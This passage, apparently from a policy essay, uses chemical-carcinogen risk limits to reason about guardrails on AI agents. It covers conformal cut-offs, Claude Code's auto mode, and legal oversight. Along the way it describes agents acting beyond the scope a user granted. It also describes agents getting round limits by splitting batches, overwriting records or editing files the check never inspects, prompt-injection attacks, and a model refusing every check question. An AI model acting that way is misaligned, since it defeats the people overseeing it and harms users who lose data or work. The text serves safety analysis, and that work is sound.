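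EFSA's defenders can reply that any risk figure would have been misleading. On Mantel and Bryan's curve, a margin of 10,000 corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 16 million, roughly 160 times lower than on the straight line. The margin is the same on either curve, so EFSA's *Assessing the safety of genotoxic and carcinogenic impurities* presents it as an indication of concern that "does not quantify the risk as such". The straight line would also turn the toddlers' margin of 48 into a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 480. That is an alarming figure to publish when it assumes that their exposure will stay at a toddler's level for life and the exposure estimate could be several times too high or too low.

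The straight-line figure can also be too low, because it applies the whole margin of 10,000 to extending the curve and leaves none for differences in sensitivity. For a person 100 times as sensitive as the rats, a margin of 10,000 shrinks to 100, and the straight line then gives a risk of 1 in 1,000. Regulators could keep the margin for ranking substances and publish it with the range of risks that plausible curves imply. This would meet the Norwegian objection without overstating the precision of the data.

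### An illustration: limiting how much an agent deletes

An operator whose guardrail has no trustworthy probabilities could use the method for actions with a measurable size, such as the amount of a payment, the number of records deleted or the number of people who gain access to a file. In an invented example, a service uses an agent to delete out-of-date records from customers' databases. Testers run the agent in a sandbox on copies of real databases and count a run as harmful if it permanently deletes something important that the customer still needed.

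| Records deleted in a run | Runs | Harmful runs | Share harmful |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 500 | 6 | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 250 | 50% |

A standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, fitted to the logarithm of the number of records, puts the 10% level at about 100,000 records, with a lower 95% confidence limit of about 81,000. With a tenth as many runs and the same shares, the lower limit would drop to about 52,000, so the operator again has a reason to test properly. Suppose the operator rounds 81,000 down to 80,000.

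The operator then needs a margin, and it has to choose its own factors because there are no rats in this case. It might allow a factor of 10 because live databases are messier than test copies and the agent may behave differently when it detects a test. It might allow another 10 because some customers' records are more fragile than others, and a third because a size at which one run in ten does serious harm is a bad place to start. Together these give a margin of 1,000:

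80,000 ÷ 1,000 = 80 records

The guardrail would approve deletions of up to 80 records automatically and send larger ones to a person. Ordinary software can count records, so nobody has to calibrate a language model's score. Setting the limit also took 1,500 test runs, far fewer than the roughly 3 million labelled actions needed to confirm a risk below one in a million.

The operator should still do the Norwegian committee's calculation. If risk rises in proportion to the number of records deleted, a deletion of 80 records carries a risk of 10% ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. If agents make 100,000 deletions of that size in a year, the operator should expect 10 serious harms, which is its entire harm budget. If live databases also turn out to be ten times as risky as the test copies, it should expect 100. An operator that expects so many deletions needs a larger margin. A margin of 10,000 would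 cut the limit to 8 records. A person would then have to approve most of the work, and it might be better to redesign the tool so that customers can recover what it deletes.

The European rule about avoidable exposure also applies here. If the agent can archive old records instead of deleting them, it should do so even when there are only five. A low limit is also no reason for the operator to give a deletion tool to an agent that doesn't need one.

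### Actions without a dose

The method fails completely for actions whose danger doesn't depend on an amount. A message containing one administrator's password can do more damage than one containing 10,000 product descriptions. For such actions, the operator has to either ban the action or estimate p, even if the estimate is poor.

Even when an agent's actions can be measured by size, one unit may be much more dangerous than another. Deleting a customer's only copy of a contract is worse than deleting a thousand log entries. Nitrosamines also vary in potency. Schrenk and colleagues could calculate lower limits for five of them, and the highest was about 13 times the lowest, so they treated the whole group as though it were as potent as its worst member. An operator could likewise test several types of record separately and apply the strictest limit it finds to every type it hasn't tested.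 That limit would be needlessly strict for log entries, but the operator could relax it by testing them.

### Sudden jumps

Toxicologists assume that the share of animals with tumours rises fairly smoothly between the doses they test, but software often has sharp boundaries. Suppose an email provider suspends any account that sends more than 100 messages an hour, which would cut a customer off from its own clients. Tests would show no harm at 50 messages an hour and harm every time at 500. A smooth curve fitted to those results could put the 10% level almost anywhere between the two, and repeating the same tests would not narrow that range.

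Reading the provider's rules would justify a smaller safety margin. Similarly, when toxicologists have good evidence that a carcinogen has a threshold, and understand why, the UK committee accepts dividing the starting dose by a much smaller factor, often 100. An operator that knows the provider's suspension rule could safely allow 90 messages an hour, with hardly any margin, as long as it counts everything the account sends and the provider doesn't change the rule.

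Smaller actions aren't always safer. If a customer wants to delete 100 linked invoices and the agent's limit stops it after 80, the accounts may no longer balance, even though deleting all 100 would have been fine. The guardrail should therefore check the size of the whole job before it starts and refer the job to a person if it is too large.

### Splitting an action to stay under the limit

An agent that has to delete 8,000 records can do it in 100 batches of 80, each within the limit. Food regulators avoid this problem by adding up everything a person eats, so ten small portions count the same as one large one. The operator should do the same by limiting the total for each customer over a day or longer, across all sessions and agents.

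For different substances, EFSA has a counterpart to the EPA's hazard index, which Hougaard Bennekou and colleagues give in words:

combined margin = 1 ÷ (1/M<sub>1</sub> + 1/M<sub>2</sub> + …)

Here M<sub>1</sub>, M<sub>2</sub> and so on are the margins of the separate substances. The combined margin is always smaller than any of them, and combining margins can change the conclusion. *Re‐evaluation of potassium nitrite (E 249) and sodium nitrite (E 250)* looked at two nitrosamines in processed food. At average exposure, each had a margin above 10,000 in every age group. When the assessors added the two exposures and treated both chemicals as equally potent, the margin fell below 10,000 for toddlers, children and adolescents in some dietary surveys. An operator can combine the margins for an agent's deletions and its changes to file permissions in the same way.

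A daily total still leaves some ways round the limit. An agent that has reached its deletion limit might overwrite the remaining records with blanks, which the guardrail would count as edits. Regulators who restrict nitrosamines in one food don't face this problem, because the chemicals don't adapt to the restriction. To prevent such workarounds, the guardrail should count how many records an action would remove or change, whichever command the agent uses.

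## Setting the cut-off and testing it

A limit on size won't stop an agent from emailing a password, so for most dangerous actions the operator still needs a guardrail that scores each action and a cut-off on that score. The operator can choose the cut-off by testing the guardrail on actions that people have already judged. This is far more practical than estimating a risk of one in a million, because the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. But it takes many dangerous examples, and the measured miss rate depends heavily on which ones the tester picks. Tests of the guardrail in Claude Code have produced miss rates from about 6% to 81%.

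### Collecting and labelling test actions

The operator starts with two sets of actions, one that the guardrail should block and one that it should allow. Harmless actions are easy to find because nearly all real traffic is harmless. In the invented service only 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, so a tester who labelled randomly chosen actions would have to label about 30 million to find 3,000 dangerous ones.

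Testers therefore look where dangerous actions are more common, or create their own. Anthropic took 52 dangerous actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan interrupted agents partway through ordinary computer tasks and had a model propose a next step, sometimes asking for an unsafe one. Human labellers judged 17 of the 105 proposals meant to be unsafe to be only off-topic. A tester who had labelled the proposals by what the model had been asked for would have counted 17 correct decisions as misses.

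People also disagree about labels. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), three reviewer personas (cautious, pragmatic and compliance-minded) labelled the same 125 difficult actions. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they differed mostly over how much risk to tolerate. An operator can reduce this disagreement by writing down what counts as serious harm before labelling starts.

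Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan gave their labellers the same information the guardrail would have, which is a fair way to compare guardrails. An operator with a harm budget should instead label each action by what it would have done, because a customer loses the same files whether or not the guardrail could have detected the danger.

### The trade-off curve

The guardrail then scores every action in both sets, and the tester counts the errors at each possible cut-off. Here are invented results for 1,000 dangerous and 10,000 harmless actions, scored from 0 to 100. The last two columns apply the same error rates to a year of the invented service.

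| Block at or above | Dangerous actions missed (of 1,000) | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Serious harms a year | False blocks a year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 | 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| 50 | 60 | 100 | 600 | 1 million |
| 20 | 10 | 800 | 100 | 8 million |
| 5 | 1 | 4,000 | 10 | 40 million |

Each cut-off is one point on a curve of misses against false blocks. Only the cut-off in the last row meets the harm budget of 10, and it blocks 40% of harmless actions, which few customers would put up with. The operator then needs a better guardrail or a less powerful agent, because choosing another cut-off can't solve the problem.

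*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses a standard result in statistics to show that the information a guardrail has limits how good its curve can be. If two situations look identical to a guardrail, it needs more information to separate them. A cleverer rule won't help, and neither will a committee of guardrails that all see the same thing. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and text, in which the only difference was whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted material that the agent had read. A guardrail that saw only the action could do no better than chance. With the context, one small model gave the unauthorised case the higher score in 116 pairs. A smaller model did so in only 15 pairs and scored both cases the same in the other 108.

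Testers should also allow for how rare dangerous actions are in real use. In *StepShield* (2026), the best guardrail caught 95.4% of bad cases and raised false alarms on 5.6% of good ones. Bad cases made up 8.1% of the test set, so about 60% of its alarms were correct. In the invented service, where 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, about 1 alarm in 590 would be correct at the same error rates.

The operator should test the chosen cut-off on new cases, because a cut-off picked for doing well on one set of actions will usually look a little better on that set than anywhere else. The difference can be small. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a paper on a research guardrail, repeated its evaluation with a cut-off chosen on separate data and got comparable results.

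A guardrail also needs to be tested on new cases after it is changed. After Apollo Research showed Anthropic some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened its guardrail, and Apollo retested it with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Apollo would not have found these new misses if it had retested only the attacks the old version had missed.

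### A cut-off with a guarantee

A method called conformal risk control turns a set of test scores into a cut-off with a mathematical guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, state it for many kinds of error. For missed actions it is simple. The operator names a target miss rate, has the guardrail score n dangerous examples, and takes the most permissive cut-off that satisfies

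(misses among the examples + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target miss rate

Suppose the operator has 99 dangerous examples and a target miss rate of 5%. It can accept four misses, since (4 + 1) ÷ 100 is 5%. It sorts the examples by score and puts the cut-off at the fifth-lowest score, so that the guardrail misses the four below it.

This works because the next dangerous action, if it comes from the same source as the 99 examples, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when they are all ranked by score. The guardrail misses it only if it lands in one of the lowest five places, which has a 5% chance.

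The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, or probabilities at all. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds for any score, and that poor calibration only makes the chosen cut-off less stable. If dangerous actions don't tend to score higher than harmless ones, the guarantee still holds, but the guardrail will have to block nearly everything.

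The guarantee holds on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a program that marks growths in images of the gut, with a target of missing 10% of each growth. They set the cut-off with 1,000 images, measured the misses on 781 others, and repeated this for 1,000 random divisions of the images. The miss rate averaged 9.87% but typically varied by about 1 percentage point between divisions, so many of the individual cut-offs missed slightly more than 10%.

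The method depends on two conditions. The first is that future dangerous actions resemble the examples, so calibration on ordinary cases does not hold against someone who tampers with the guardrail's input. The second is that a stricter cut-off never makes the error worse. This is true of misses but may not be true of total harm, since stopping an agent halfway through a job can itself cause harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can fail by almost any amount when the second condition is not met. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) offers guarantees for such cases.

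### How many dangerous examples it takes

Even if the guardrail misses none of the examples, the left side of the formula is still 1 ÷ (n + 1). The next dangerous action has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring lower than every example, so nobody can use n examples to certify a lower miss rate unless the cut-off blocks everything. With 52 examples, the lowest rate anyone could certify is about 1.9%, which would mean about 190 serious harms a year in the invented service.

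To stay within its budget of 10, the service needs a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, which takes at least 999 dangerous examples to establish. With exactly 999, the operator has to set the cut-off at the lowest score among them. Although a cut-off of 5 missed only 1 of 1,000 examples in the invented test above, the formula gives a miss rate of 2 ÷ 1,001, or about 1 in 500, so the operator would have to lower the cut-off again.

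An average guarantee may also be too weak. With 999 examples and the cut-off at the lowest score, there is still about a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 1 in 1,000, and about a 5% chance that it is above 3 in 1,000. An operator that wants 95% confidence in its own cut-off needs about 3,000 dangerous examples without a single miss:

0.999<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 5%

If the guardrail misses one, the number rises to about 4,700.

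Three thousand examples is a lot, but confirming a risk below one in a million would take 3 million labelled actions. The test needs fewer because it uses only dangerous actions, so it can't measure how often the operator's agents will propose them. If the operator writes most of the examples itself, the guarantee also covers only actions like the ones it thought of.

### Twenty-three judges and 132 test items

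Ray tested how well cut-offs work when they are set from few examples. In the study, 23 language models scored the same 132 items from AgentDojo, a public set of tests for agents. The items were 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals. Ray repeatedly split them in half, used the conformal method to set a cut-off on one half, and measured the errors on the other.

At a target miss rate of 5%, the method set all 23 judges to block everything, regardless of their quality, because there were too few dangerous items. Half of the 35 dangerous items is 17 or 18, and even with 18, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee without blocking everything is 1 ÷ (18 + 1), or about 5.3%.

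At a target of 10%, Ray's reference judge missed only 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless requests. With so few examples, the cut-off had to be the lowest score that any attack in the half received, so a single innocent-looking attack could lower it. Some of the attackers' goals did look innocent, because the judges were given only a short text without its context. At a target of 20%, the same judge missed 13.8% of the attacks, but with so few cases the true figure could have been above 26%.

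A judge that separates dangerous from harmless actions well blocks far fewer harmless ones at the same target. On a different set of 60 labelled actions, again with a 10% target, one small model blocked 3% of harmless actions, a weaker one blocked 58%, and the weakest had to block all of them to meet the target.

People often summarise a judge by the chance that it scores a random dangerous case above a random harmless one. Across the 23 judges, this ranged from 66% to 86%. It's a poor guide to choosing a guardrail, because what matters to customers is how a judge performs at low rates of false blocks. At those rates, three judges that all scored about 81% on this measure caught visibly different shares of the dangerous cases.

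### Blocking changes what the agent does next

All of these tests use a fixed list of actions, but a real agent reacts when the guardrail blocks it. Ray describes two systems that no such test could tell apart. Their agents propose the same actions when nothing is blocked, and their guardrails make the same errors. After a block, one agent stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. An operator can find this difference only by running the agent with the guardrail switched on.

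Ray did this with a small model as the agent. Each of 949 runs contained an attack, in the form of instructions hidden in material that the agent would read. Ray repeated the runs with two guardrails:

| Guardrail | Tool requests blocked | Successful attacks (of 949) | User's task completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Light | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

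The strict guardrail stopped most attacks by blocking most actions, harmful or not. On office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a guardrail, it cut the share of completed tasks from 26% to 16%. The light guardrail's improvement could be due to chance.

In a second experiment, Ray compared 389 runs one by one, with and without a guardrail. The strict guardrail prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only when it was on. The light guardrail prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was on. Ray concludes that blocking one action can push an agent into a different attack. That is plausible, though some of these cases may be random variation, because without a guardrail, 45 attacks succeeded the first time and 38 the second.

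A guardrail can also classify single actions well but hardly change the outcome of whole tasks. The best one Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested classified 79.9% of single actions correctly but prevented only 2 of 17 unsafe completions in their live runs.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published more about its guardrail, which it calls auto mode, than most companies have about theirs. New terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

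The guardrail allows some actions without checking them: tools that only read or search, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo. It sends other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, to the two-stage check. Both stages use the same language model and see the same material, but only the second reasons before it decides.

The guardrail receives the user's messages and the agent's requests, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the guardrail to make a bad decision, and it removes the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic also tried giving the guardrail everything, which made it worse at catching overeager actions. Giving it only the agent's requests produced the fewest misses, but the guardrail blocked things that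 users had plainly asked for.

The 0.4% false-block rate comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, so the true rate for similar work is probably between 0.3% and 0.5%. The 17% miss rate is much less certain because it is based on about 9 misses in 52 cases. Its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%, or 900 to 3,000 serious harms a year in the invented service. The 52 cases also leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

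In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guardrail had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the guardrail's instructions, but every change made the guardrail worse overall.

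The comparison with people uses a much larger sample. In the study of 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission request in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring human approval for every command as well would therefore have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943.

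People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. But the testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, and developers might be more careful with their own code. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually reads every request, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

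Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If no user is present, it ends the session. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 100 checked actions will rarely reach either limit by mistake, but one of 5,000 would average 20 false blocks. Operators who leave agents running for days may want a limit that grows with the length of the session.

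In the invented service, an 11% miss rate and a 0.4% false-block rate would mean 1,100 serious harms and about 400,000 false blocks a year. The guardrail would prevent 8,900 serious harms, and roughly 1 block in 46 would be correct. That is a worthwhile trade-off for a developer who loses a few seconds to each false block, but 1,100 harms is 110 times the budget. If the operator can't improve the guardrail, it has to give its agents fewer chances to do damage, so that they propose about 90 dangerous actions a year instead of 10,000.

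### Why an outside test found 81% misses

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April and found that it missed 81% of dangerous actions, with a 95% interval of 74% to 87%. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling a computing job or deleting old files. Each made the user's aim clear but not the permitted scope. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded that scope and blocked 22 of the 111 that didn't.

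This is partly because 37% of the actions never reached the model. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often edited the underlying files instead, and auto mode allows edits inside the project without a check. But the model still missed 70% of the actions it did check. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases.

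*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a November rerun of the same requests with newer versions of three products. Claude Code's guardrail missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 and OpenAI Codex's missed 78 of 84. These figures don't rank the products reliably, because each guardrail judged its own agent's actions, and Claude Code's agent proposed far fewer out-of-scope ones. When Yang and colleagues sent the same 24 actions to Claude Code's guardrail twice more, it missed 10 and then 16.

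Yang and colleagues also found why the miss rates were so high. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked for old files from certain projects to be deleted, and the answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the guardrail allowed it. When the researchers added the missing rule to the request, the guardrail blocked the same action.

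Across all three products, stating the rules cut the miss rate from 67–92% to 8–26%. It also reduced false blocks, since giving a guardrail more information can reduce both kinds of error. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

A stronger model was not a substitute for the rules. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced the usual model, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the new model refused to answer any of the second-stage questions, and the product treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134. Measuring only the miss rate would have made the guardrail look better than before.

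The table puts the tests of Claude Code's guardrail side by side.

| Test actions | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Artificial data leaks (Anthropic) | 5.7% of 1,000 | not measured |
| Clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 11% of 1,053 | not measured |
| Real overeager actions (Anthropic) | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |
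| Ambiguous requests, newer version (Yang and colleagues) | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| The same actions with the rules stated (Yang and colleagues) | 8% of 24 | 2% of 52 |

An operator with a harm budget has to count cases where the guardrail fails to enforce a rule it was never given, because the colleague still loses the files. The operator should build its test set from the mix of dangers that its own agents produce. If 9,000 of the invented service's dangerous actions were clear-cut and 1,000 were ambiguous, the guardrail would miss 11% of the clear-cut actions and 81% of the ambiguous ones, or 1,800 in all. Almost half of those misses would come from the ambiguous tenth, and the simplest remedy would be to ask customers what their agents may touch.

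### Holding an action for review

A guardrail that can only allow or block has to treat a doubtful action as if it were clearly safe or clearly dangerous. Some guardrails can also hold an action until someone has looked at it. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that calculates two scores. The first measures the immediate danger of the proposed action, and the second also accounts for risk that has built up over the run. The guardrail blocks the action if the first score is too high, holds it if only the second is, and otherwise allows it. The second score can rise even when each step looks routine, such as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link.

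Lin and colleagues set both cut-offs with a conformal method, but they used safe runs, which are much easier to collect than dangerous ones. They recorded the highest score in each safe run and placed the cut-off so that only a chosen share of safe runs would set off an alert. This method limits false alerts but does not guarantee a limit on misses.

On new runs from the same collection as the calibration runs, the guardrail caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alerts on 3.7% of safe ones. With the same cut-offs on AgentDojo, it caught 76.9% of unsafe runs and raised false alerts on 29.4% of safe ones. An operator that buys a guardrail with a cut-off set by the vendor should expect a similar drop in accuracy until it recalibrates on its own traffic.

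In a live test of 100 cases with GPT-5.1 as the agent, the safety rate on the 48 unsafe cases rose from 19% with no guardrail to 73% with this one. The agent completed 47 of the 52 harmless tasks, down from 49 with no guardrail. This trade-off was better than any of the six other guardrails achieved. But the tests treat holds and blocks alike, so they don't show how well a person would decide the held cases.

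The benefit of human review depends heavily on how many dangerous actions the reviewers refuse. Suppose the operator of the invented service adds a hold verdict that sends actions to human reviewers. Each year, it catches 1,000 of the 1,100 dangerous actions that the guardrail would have missed, along with 100,000 harmless ones. At two minutes each, reviewing them would keep about two people busy full time. If the reviewers refuse 90% of the dangerous actions, serious harms fall to 200 a year. If they refuse only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the total is 964.

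Reviewers in this example would see about 100 harmless actions for every dangerous one, and would soon learn to click "approve". False alarms are even more common on harder cases. For the 125 difficult actions in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the guardrail could catch every dangerous action only by flagging nearly every harmless one, and the policy with the lowest loss sent almost everything to a person.

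People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions that come up less often. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before starting work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety. Still, an operator could group related actions held for review into one decision, with a plain account of what would change. The operator can also slip actions known to be dangerous into the queue, as the researchers did with the testers, and measure how many its reviewers refuse.

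## Who sets the limit, who may change it and who checks

An operator can use test results to estimate how many harms to expect at each cut-off, but somebody still has to decide how many to accept. In chemical regulation, several bodies share that decision and can correct one another. With AI agents, the same company often sets the limit, builds the guardrail, tests it and decides whether the results are good enough. European and Californian law leaves most of this to the companies, though it increasingly requires them to write down their limits. An operator can reduce the problem by recording each cut-off so that somebody else can check and challenge it.

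### How regulators divide the work

In the United States, Congress usually states a standard in words, such as "reasonable certainty of no harm", and an agency turns it into a number. The agency publishes its proposal with reasons, takes comments from anyone, and must answer the main objections before it issues a final rule. People affected by the rule can then challenge it in court.

Every stage of this process has changed a limit. Outside comments helped persuade the FDA to relax its figure from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 million, courts threw out OSHA's benzene standard and EPA's vinyl chloride rule, and Congress removed pesticides from the Delaney clause. The process is also very slow. The FDA banned Red No. 3 in food 35 years after its finding on the dye. An agent service can't wait that long, but it can copy the requirement that whoever proposes a limit give reasons to someone with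 the power to reject it.

### Keeping the estimate apart from the decision

The Red Book advises separating risk assessment from risk management, but its final chapter, the National Academies' *Recommendations*, rejects separating the people who do them. The committee opposed proposals, including a bill in Congress, to move risk assessment to a body outside the agencies. It had looked for clear evidence that agencies with separate staffs kept policy out of their assessments better than others, and found none.

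Separating assessors from decision-makers also causes problems. Assessors need to know which options are under discussion so that they can calculate people's exposure under each, and decision-makers need to hear directly how weak the evidence is. The committee thought the main problem was that scientists knew too little about the hazards, which reorganisation would not solve.

It recommended better procedures instead. Before deciding whether to regulate, an agency should publish a written assessment that distinguishes its scientific findings from its policy judgements. It should often do the same when it decides not to act. An independent panel should review the assessment before the agency announces a plan, because agencies listen less to criticism afterwards. The panel should exclude the agency's employees, and members should stand aside if they or their employers have a substantial interest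 in the substance or have taken a public position on it. The agency doesn't have to follow the panel's advice but should respond publicly to important criticisms. In an emergency, it can act first and submit its assessment for review promptly afterwards.

The committee also wanted every agency to adopt written guidelines for handling gaps in the evidence. Callahan and Sexton report that EPA was the only federal agency to do so, beginning with cancer guidelines in 1986.

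According to Brown and Goble, many in risk assessment were uneasy about the 1983 model from the beginning. An assessor has to make judgements that science can't settle, and calling the result "science" can hide those judgements from the people who ought to debate them. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) supplemented the 1983 model with a "less linear and more interactive" one, organised around issues that arise at every step. A later report from the same council recommended that the public take part in the assessment itself. *Welcome pointer for the politics of danger*, a review of that report in Times Higher Education, welcomed the change because people trusted the government no more than before and still opposed hazardous facilities as strongly.

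The critics are right that no assessment is free of policy, but this makes the distinction more useful to an operator. Suppose a guardrail misses 60 of 1,000 dangerous test actions, a miss rate of 6%. A product manager argues that deleting a file shouldn't count as serious harm if a backup exists. Adopting this rule removes 200 of the test actions, including 50 of the misses, so the miss rate falls to 10 in 800, or 1.25%. The guardrail still blocks the same actions as before. The manager may well be right about backups, but the company has changed which harms it counts, and whoever owns the limit should make that decision openly. In a small company, one engineer may do both jobs but can still record the two judgements separately.

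### Courts after *Loper Bright*

In 1984, the Supreme Court ruled in *Chevron* that judges should accept an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now have to decide for themselves what a law means.

In *Red Flags for Red 3*, Shaheen asks whether the end of *Chevron* deference could help manufacturers overturn the ban on the dye. Shaheen worries that judges know much less than the FDA about food dyes, but concludes that a court would probably uphold the ban because the Delaney clause contains no exception for small risks. The end of *Chevron* matters little for a law this strict. When the FDA and EPA tried to create such an exception, they lost even with *Chevron* in force, because the courts found the text clear and so never considered whether to defer to the agencies.

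Agencies' interpretations of looser statutory wording are more open to legal challenge. In the Green No. 5 case, the 6th Circuit accepted the FDA's view that the Delaney Clause doesn't cover impurities. *Loper Bright* leaves earlier rulings standing, but a consumer group could ask a court elsewhere to interpret the clause afresh, and that court would owe the FDA's view less deference than before. The EPA could face similar challenges over what Congress meant by an "ample margin of safety".

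The decision is about the meaning of laws. Judges still defer to agencies on facts, such as how many tumours a chemical causes, and Congress can still give an agency express power to choose a number. If a future American law required AI companies to keep risks "reasonable" without saying who decides, judges would have the final word on its meaning.

### Who chooses a guardrail's cut-off today

For the coding agents described earlier, the developer makes most of the choices by writing the guardrail's instructions. Customers' administrators and users can adjust or override some of these choices, but users set a numerical risk limit only in research systems such as *CORA*.

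| Task | Cancer-causing chemicals in the US | Guardrail on a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| State the standard | Congress | The developer |
| Turn it into a number | An agency, with published reasons | Usually nobody |
| Object before it takes effect | Anyone | No regular procedure |
| Overrule the decision | Courts and Congress | Administrators and users, in part |
| Check the results | The agency and outside scientists | The developer and some outside testers |

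Anthropic and OpenAI's published test results don't include the number of harms the companies would accept. A miss rate can't serve as a limit because the number of harms also depends on how many dangerous actions the agents propose.

People outside the service have the least say. A patient whose clinic uses an agent can't adjust the guardrail and may not know it exists.

### What European and Californian law requires

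The closest thing to a legal limit is *Article 9* of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to reduce risk until what remains, from each hazard and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The article gives no number and doesn't specify who judges, so the provider has to decide, at least at first. Providers also have to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which should stop them from choosing a threshold after seeing the results.

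*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "acceptable" using the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. A provider could then determine when to stop adding safeguards. But British regulators combine the principle with an upper limit on risk that no company may exceed, and Article 9 of the Act sets no such limit.

The article isn't in force for most purposes. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the start date for the high-risk rules as December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed the rules partly because its standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 these bodies had published one of the standards, which covers quality management.

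Many agents will probably never fall under Article 9. One way for a system to count as high-risk is to be a safety component of a product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, excludes software used solely for purposes such as user assistance, efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that files invoices is therefore unlikely to qualify this way, though one that screens job applicants would count as high-risk under a separate list of uses.

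Since December 2, 2026, the same regulation has prohibited AI systems in the EU that are intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also prohibits other systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and it mentions "runtime prompt guardrails" as a possible safeguard. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Someone therefore still has to decide what miss rate is low enough.

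Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its fourth commitment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, is to specify criteria for accepting a risk, determine whether the model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to proceed. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, a law firm's summary, adds that developers compare each risk with tiers they defined in advance. They also allow a safety margin for gaps in their tests and for people getting round the safeguards. This margin serves the same purpose as the factors in EFSA's margin of exposure. Unlike following an official standard, signing the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the AI Act.

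California has relied mainly on disclosure. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, which the governor signed on September 29, 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, follow and publish a safety framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says the law is meant to clarify how developers define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law also provides for reports of serious safety incidents and protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than a 2024 bill the governor vetoed.

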